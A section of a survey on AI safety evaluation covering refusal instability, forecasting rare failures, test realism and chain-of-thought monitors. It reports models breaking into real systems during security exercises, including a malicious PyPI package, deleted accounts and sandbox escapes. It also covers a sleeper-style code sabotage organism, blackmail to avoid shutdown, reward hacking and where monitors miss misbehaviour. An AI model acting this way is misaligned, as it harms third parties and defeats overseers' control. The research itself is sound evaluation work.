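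Larsen measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs, using four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and an AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across their 20 answers. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% got different labels from the five seeds. At temperature 0, where a model should always give the same answer, 5% to 12% still got different labels, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

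For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Higher temperatures made the models less consistent but did not make them comply more often on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3%, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

A change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip in these figures, so they don't show that a quarter of dangerous requests sometimes succeed. Much of the instability also came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what the model should do. Larsen classed 89% of the copyright prompts as unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm.

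Other studies also found failures that brief testing had missed. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), every model scored high on safety in brief testing but failed some of the time under repeated sampling. Repeated sampling also changed how the models compared, so a buyer looking for the safest one could have chosen differently. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful answers at every temperature tested and concludes that three or fewer samples per prompt cannot rule out failures.

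Sampling the same prompts repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing new ones if the goal is to put an upper bound on the overall failure rate. With a budget of 3,000 answers, one answer to each of 3,000 different prompts gives the tightest bound, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. But repeated sampling shows which prompts came close to producing a failure.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

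In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures from each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand queries may all produce harmless answers and still have very different elicitation probabilities. The highest of these indicate how high the probabilities are likely to get in a much larger set of queries.

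Measuring a very small probability by sampling requires a very large number of outputs. So in most of the experiments, the researchers chose one specific harmful output and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens. This calculation takes a single pass through the model.

They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line:

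ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. The researchers assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

The forecast for the riskiest of n queries starts from the score ψ that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S, the fraction of queries that score above ψ, to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) then converts that score back into a probability.

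Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01% and the top 0.1% of at least 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If the line stays straight, it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
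| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The researchers tested two groups of behaviours. The first was giving out harmful information about 10 chemical and 9 biological topics, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each. The second was choosing answers to multiple-choice questions that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. For these questions, they used 100,000 variations of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked those forecasts against sets up to roughly a thousand times larger.

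The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries influenced the forecast as much as the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value fit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
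| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: probability for the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of system prompts above a risk threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

In the first row, the extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For the average error to reach 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. These large misses mostly involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimating the risk can persuade a developer to release an unsafe model, and the extreme-value forecast did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

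The third row covers cases where no single query is very risky. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is over 99%.

The probability of one exact sentence is only a proxy for the chance of a harmful answer, because a model could phrase the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but extended only to 10,000 queries.

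Jones and colleagues did not check forecasts at the scale of a large deployment. Going from 1,000 tests to 100 million runs a day is a 100,000-fold increase, and they found that the method's tendency to overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

### When the queries come from a different distribution

Both the forecasts and the rule of three assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens to the forecasts when the two distributions differ.

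Suppose a developer's tests correctly indicate a failure rate of 1 in 10 million for the kinds of queries they contain. At 100 million queries a day, the developer would forecast 10 failures a day. But suppose 1% of real queries are of a kind the tests left out, and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of those. They add 1,000 failures a day, so the forecast is about 100 times too low. Running more tests of the same kinds would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

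Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test. That helps with known kinds of use, but people may use a new model differently because it can do more, and attackers adjust their requests to the model. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where test tasks differ from real ones in a known way, which a developer can correct for. An unknown difference is harder to correct for, especially when tests differ in kind from real use.

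A forecast can also fail when the distribution is right but the test set is too small to include a rare, dangerous kind of query, such as the trigger inputs that Srivastava studied. If these make up 1 query in 10,000, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 will usually all come from ordinary queries. A line fitted to those scores then provides no information about the dangerous queries, even though 10,000 of them would arrive every day in deployment.

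### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center had already studied a narrower version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The paper specified the distribution of inputs exactly and estimated how often a small model's top choice would be a particular token, or piece of text. The models had one to four layers, and the probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton studied such rare outputs because a change in the inputs can make them much more common.

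One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target token and weights each one by how likely it was to occur naturally. Another runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits the activations from each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs, so that n real cases yield n² artificial ones. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. They also report that the recombination method tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of the activations as independent when they may not be.

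The alternative method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one in a million chance, for example, is the product of six steps that each have a one in ten chance. On small models, this method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the recombination method, even though it is more biased.

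ARC has since tried to use a network's structure to estimate how likely rare outputs are. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to confirm by direct sampling in practice. The result depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million.

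*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates approximate statistics for the activations one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

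The advantage was larger for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples would need, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. Plain sampling would usually find no cases at that sample size. But these networks had random, untrained weights, and the method breaks down as networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, while acknowledging that even tiny trained networks are difficult.

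## Test scenarios that differ from real use

A test suite can be very large and still never create the situation in which a model fails. Some failures need several conditions at once. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each test, such as whether the task has a solution and whether the model can reach the internet. They allow about a million combinations, so 3,000 tests cover at most 0.3% of them. If designers set every feature by coin flip, a failure that needs only three particular conditions would still be easy to find, because those three would occur together in one test in eight, or about 375 of the 3,000. But designers don't choose features at random. People who write security exercises normally make them solvable, and even three million solvable exercises wouldn't show what a model does when it can't succeed.

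This problem is separate from evaluation awareness, because a test can leave out the conditions for a failure even if the model does not detect that it is being tested.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the computer systems of real third parties during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. They said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to released versions. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each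 with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The most serious one involved Claude Mythos 5. While attacking its fictional target, the model found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. A document in the exercise said that one of the target's users regularly installed a Python package, which did not exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. To publish a malicious package under that name, the model spent over a thousand steps trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

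The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly reached that conclusion.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet, tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model then attacked neighbouring systems, which it took for other contestants' targets, and broke into one. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it backed off within ten steps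 in only 5.5% of the runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its intended target, and then came across a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked the company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted an account.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. It eventually took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

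Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic had not yet found the Opus 4.6 case. By September, the company had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue.

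Pre-release audits had found milder forms of both problems. For example, one model had justified price-fixing in a simulated business, and another had searched for users' credentials. But the audits provided no evidence that models would do anything this severe. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise with mixed signs of being real and no intended solution within its scope. The lack of a solution clearly mattered for the research model. When Anthropic replayed its run with an explicit offer to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four steps of discovering that its target was gone.

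The audits had also failed to distinguish between two candidate versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one partly on tasks that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The other, trained without those tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

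This kind of failure can happen without a misconfiguration. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the model was deliberately given internet access for that test.

### Replicating the incidents

Anthropic then built a test with the missing conditions. The model gets a capture-the-flag task on a realistic but simulated internet, and the only solution lies outside the task's stated scope. An automated auditor runs the simulation and tries to draw out misbehaviour. A run counts as severely harmful if the model does something such as break into a third party's system, plant malicious software or deceive a person. Of 150 runs with Mythos 5, 82% were severely harmful. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos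 5.1, which are both newer models.

Anthropic also tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, when they could not otherwise complete a task. A third scenario copied parts of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
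|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of scenario. A developer who ran only the Hugging Face test would have seen no problem with any of these models. Mythos 5.1 looks like the safest of the five in the sandbox test, but it did severe harm in a third of the security exercises. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, did less harm in the security exercises than either of the newest models.

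Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates at face value. The auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Whenever a model did severe harm, its reasoning had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. If clumsy details reveal the simulation, the result is weaker evidence of what the model would do to real systems.

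Comparisons between models can also mislead. Anthropic's alignment researchers point out that people searching for failures often end up with scenarios tailored to the models they were working with. A lower failure rate for another model may just mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

The replication also can't show how often these conditions arise in practice. If one agent run in 1,000 combined an impossible task with unclear permission, a failure rate of 82% under those conditions would mean 820 severely harmful runs per million. If only one run in a million did, the expected number would be less than one per million.

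### A flaw that needs several sessions

Researchers can check audits more directly with model organisms, because they know which flaw the audit should find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes several such checks. In the most recent, researchers trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions that shared a memory file, which stores notes between sessions.

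The audit did not detect the flaw. Running more separate test sessions would not help, because each would start without the history that triggers the behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring caught the harmful behaviour. A monitor doesn't need to create the triggering conditions, as long as it reads the activity when they occur. The company's training monitors also flagged the data the researchers had used to create the flaw.

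Audits had succeeded in all the earlier exercises:

| Model with a known flaw | Who investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained to be subtly misaligned and hard to expose | People | Found the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to show 10 different quirks | Automated auditor | Found 7 of the 10 |
| Four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Automated auditor | Rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
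| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic | A person with an automated auditor | Found all three and cleared two harmless models |

These results are encouraging, but only the Haiku exercise involved extensive work to make the flaw hard to find. One of the three quirks the automated auditor missed was a form of sandbagging on research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

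Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, which affects most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only in narrow circumstances. Coherent misalignment is easier for an audit to find because many more test inputs can reveal it. Anthropic also considers it more dangerous, since a model that is misaligned in most situations is more likely to act on a good opportunity to do harm. But a flaw that rarely appears can still do serious damage, and the sabotage in the memory-file exercise was context-dependent.

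### How much assurance audits provide

The argument against relying heavily on audits is that a clean result covers only the situations the auditors thought to create. Success with model organisms does not remove this doubt, because a new model may have a flaw that nobody thought to imitate.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the argument without running new tests on the models.

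Anthropic responds to doubts about how realistic its tests are mainly by having employees use a new model for real work before release. The *Alignment Risk Update* argues that evaluation awareness cannot affect evidence from this pilot use, because the work is not a test. Early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed reckless behaviour, including cases where the model seemed to hide what it had done.

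However, Anthropic acknowledges that employees' work is less varied and less adversarial than some test sets. The model with the memory-file flaw would not have misbehaved during pilot use either, because employees did not use models in ways that triggered the flaw. Anthropic finds this somewhat reassuring because such a model would also do no harm internally unless employees changed how they worked. But it considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, so a customer could encounter the flaw first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, still lists context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected among its limitations.

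### Scoring the wrong thing

A realistic scenario can still produce a misleading result if the scoring misses some of the model's responses. Suppose a test shows a model a harmful plan in 100 runs. The model secretly sabotages the plan in 10 runs, objects openly in its report in 70 and does nothing in 20. A detector that counts only secret actions gives a score of 10%. This correctly measures covert behaviour, but anyone who reads it as the model's overall response rate will think that the model ignored the plan in 90% of runs. A model that secretly sabotaged the plan in 10 runs and did nothing in the other 90 would get the same score.

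Scoring software can also report failures that never happened. If it checks an output file after every step and treats an empty file as a deliberate omission, it will flag any run in which the model reads its instructions before writing. Reading a few transcripts would probably correct either error, but more runs would not.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. It compares them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, read too much into anecdotes of chimpanzees signing. The paper argues that many scheming studies also rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and use unjustified language about what models want or believe.

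Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional person's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that the researchers had kept removing harmless alternatives until the harmful action was the best way left to avoid the shutdown. Lynch also pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. The experiment showed that a model could resort to blackmail, but it didn't measure how often one would do so in ordinary use.

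Other researchers replied that the critique applies to only some of the work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected to being grouped with weaker studies. The institute's paper credits his 2024 experiment with a strong control condition and acknowledges many examples of good practice.

A control condition lets researchers change one feature of a scenario and see whether it affects the behaviour. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with different additions to the transcript. With no additions, the model continued to interact with the real company's systems in about 69% of replays, often only to read data. Adding a domain record showing that the company was long established left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct prohibition in the instructions reduced it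 to zero. The replays showed, as a single transcript could not have, that the model's behaviour depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real.

Similar problems affect benchmarks for ordinary abilities. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A benchmark that measured honesty by counting factual errors would have low construct validity, because a knowledgeable liar would score better than an honest model that knew less. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that the articles often failed to define the concept being tested, used weak scoring methods and claimed more than their evidence supported, according to a Transformer report published before the review.

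### Tests built from real use

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on failures that have already happened. After incidents with a model built for long-running tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. The company reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But a developer can't build such a test until somebody has noticed the failure. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

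A broader approach is to sample ordinary conversations without looking for failures first. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

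The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. They mainly compared the new method with a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among types of prohibited content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts, which is about chance.

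Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and model. The method was good at separating common failures from rare ones, but individual forecasts could be far off. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

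On average, the new method was no better than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many rates had barely changed between models, which favours a forecast of no change. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method was closer in 8 of 11 cases. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

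Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. When the researchers removed that source, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least between these fairly similar models.

The method can also reveal new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated review of the simulated replies would have detected it before release. This is only one example of a relatively common behaviour. The simulated conversations gave models few signs that they were being tested.

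Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model choosing between a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

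Outside researchers usually can't access a company's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for data that old. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few of the situations in which those failures occur.

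Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models by how often a grader found any misaligned behaviour in the models' replies to public WildChat conversations. For 11 models, the ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's public auditing tool, which uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Everyday conversations may be a good guide to how models behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, which would call its construct validity into question. The researchers do not know which explanation is right.

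Like any limited test, a sample of real use will miss most very rare failures, and old conversations can't show what people will do with a new model's abilities. OpenAI's main study left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, and regenerated only one reply at a time. The study would have been very unlikely to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model published its malicious package about 1,400 steps into a security exercise.

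## Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

A monitor can catch a failure that no tester thought to provoke. With AI agents, it often finds the evidence in the chain of thought.

### From transcript to flag

The monitor is usually a second language model. Its prompt contains some or all of the agent's transcript, a description of the failure to look for, and scoring instructions. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) studies monitors that look for cheating on command-line coding tasks. An agent cheats when it passes the automated check without doing the intended work. The monitor scores each run from 0 (an honest solution) to 1 (clear cheating).

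A monitor flags a run when the run's score reaches a threshold. Shiromani and Richter set theirs at the 95th percentile of honest solutions' scores, which should flag about 5% of honest runs. But the monitors gave only a limited set of scores, so several runs could tie at the threshold, and the main monitor flagged 8.4% of honest runs. A threshold also has to suit both the monitor and the agent. The main monitor's was 0.30, while another monitor scored a different agent's honest solutions so highly that its threshold had to be 1.0.

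Long transcripts make the task harder, because a few harmful steps may be scattered among thousands of ordinary ones. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses a monitor that first extracts the relevant passages and then evaluates them. To give the monitor hints, a separate program splits the run into numbered steps, works out what each step changed, and compares those changes with what the user's request allowed.

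Some monitors read each action before it runs and can block it. Offline monitors read the transcript afterwards, so they can alert investigators but can't prevent the action.

### Reasoning, actions or both

Developers also choose which parts of the transcript the monitor receives. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares three options. A reasoning-only monitor reads the chain of thought but not the tool calls, tool results or final answer. An action-only monitor reads those but not the chain of thought. A full monitor, which OpenAI generally uses in practice, reads everything.

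In the study, monitors that read only the agent's actions performed modestly. Monitors that read only its reasoning did much better, and monitors that read both generally did best.

Reasoning makes less difference when the actions are revealing, as when an agent cheats on a coding task with a command that writes the expected answer into the output file. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) is a collection of 3,632 cheating runs, with copies that omit the reasoning. Shiromani and Richter report that removing the reasoning lowered a monitor's AUC from 0.97 to 0.92. AUC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen cheating run above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shiromani and Richter warn that a high average like this can hide poor performance on runs where only the reasoning reveals the cheating, which made up about 23% of the cheating runs in their data.

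A small drop in AUC can also accompany a large drop in recall. Many agents in this collection cheated because a prompt asked them to. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that hiding this prompt from monitors lowered their AUC only from 0.97 to 0.95, but lowered their recall at a 5% false positive rate from 82% to 62%. Monitors in real use don't get such a clue, so tests that leave it in the transcript will overstate recall.

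### When reasoning is a good proxy

Written reasoning can reveal a failure only if the failure requires reasoning that the model writes down, and only if the writing does not mislead the reader.

Simple failures may not meet the first condition. In some tests by Guan and colleagues, a model lacks a tool or image it needs, and the failure is pretending to have finished the task, a lie that takes no planning. These were the only misbehaviour tests where the researchers found genuine failures with no evidence in the reasoning. The few other apparent misses seemed to come from incorrect labels.

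A model may also need to write a lot and still not write anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, compares this to a revolutionary who keeps train times in a notebook but never mentions the revolution. In the medical cases described earlier, the reasoning was similarly necessary but almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex.

Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it leaves out steps. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can still follow the calculation. But a complete account in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

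A monitor can also miss a warning sign in a language it can read. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell from a model's reasoning that it was about to leak a secret. The researchers masked the secret itself. Two text monitors had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.36, while a probe that read the model's activations over the same reasoning reached 0.93. The researchers conclude that the text monitors missed a signal in the reasoning. But activations can contain information that the words do not, and the probe, unlike the text monitors, had learned from labelled examples. A more capable text monitor might therefore have done little better.

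### How often models omit an influence

*Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 reasoning models questions with hints in the prompt and identified 10,276 answers that the hints had influenced. A language model judged that the reasoning explicitly acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%).

The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It differed even between related models, and was 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. A second grading method raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 97.6% but lowered the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%.

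A monitor's recall can differ from these figures. A monitor might flag an influence that the model never states, for example because the reasoning jumps to an answer it doesn't support, or it might miss an acknowledgement in the middle of a long text. Hints are also more conspicuous than most influences in ordinary use, so models may mention them more often.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

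Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Each evaluation needs a correct answer that does not depend on the reasoning, and the researchers obtain that answer in three ways.

Intervention evaluations change one feature of the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. Suppose a model picks option D on a multiple-choice question 25% of the time, and 85% of the time when the prompt says that a professor favours D. As in the medical comparison, subtraction shows that the hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%. Nobody can tell which 60 these are, so a monitor gets the full recall score if it reports an influence in at least 71% of the D answers.

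This rule can overstate the monitor's accuracy. If the model followed the hint 80 times and guessed D by luck 5 times, a monitor that correctly flagged 60 answers would miss a quarter of the influenced ones and still receive a perfect score. To measure false positives, the researchers tell the monitor that the hint was present even when it was not, so it has to rely on the model's output.

Process evaluations use maths and physics problems with only a few known solutions. Experts list the theorems each solution requires. In one problem, the model has to calculate a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels. A correct answer should involve the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation together with hyperbolic identities, and the monitor looks for one of these in the reasoning. A model that answers incorrectly may still have used one of them and made an arithmetic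 mistake, so these evaluations measure only the monitor's recall.

Outcome-property evaluations test for something that researchers can establish from the model's actions or answer. They include impossible coding tasks like the one described earlier and a test that gives an agent a copy of OpenAI's code, a normal task, and a sabotage instruction that the monitor doesn't see.

The researchers combine recall and the false positive rate into one score:

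g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

Unlike accuracy, this score does not change when failures become rarer, so it allows comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. But it gives false alarms much less weight than they have in a real deployment, where harmless runs vastly outnumber failures:

| Hypothetical monitor | Recall | False positive rate | g-mean² | False alarms per million harmless runs |
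|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every run | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Flags half of all runs at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 500,000 |
| Flags readily | 90% | 12% | 0.79 | 120,000 |
| Flags cautiously | 80% | 1% | 0.79 | 10,000 |

The last two monitors have the same score, but the first of them would create 12 times as many false alarms.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same metric but treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the evaluated model. This is hard to reconcile with Guan and colleagues' finding that scores for the same model generally rose when they used more capable monitors. A change in the score therefore reflects a change in the model only if the monitor stays the same.

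### Results by reasoning length and model

Longer reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, and monitorability generally increased with its length. Developers can often set how long a model reasons. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one's capability while being easier to monitor. The researchers call the extra computation and small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". They trained only one model of each size, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison.

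Among the models that Guan and colleagues compared, OpenAI's o3-mini was the easiest to monitor relative to the length of its reasoning, followed by GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model were about equally easy to monitor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was the least informative, although its actions were relatively easy to monitor. The comparison between companies used only tests without tools. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may interpret the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily.

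The averages combine very different results. Scores were very low on a test of sycophancy, in which a model judges whether the writer of an anecdote behaved badly and may side with the user. In most tests of misbehaviour, recall was high but false positives lowered the score. Some of those false positives were debatable, because monitors often flagged agents that attempted sabotage but failed, and the original labels counted these failed attempts as harmless.

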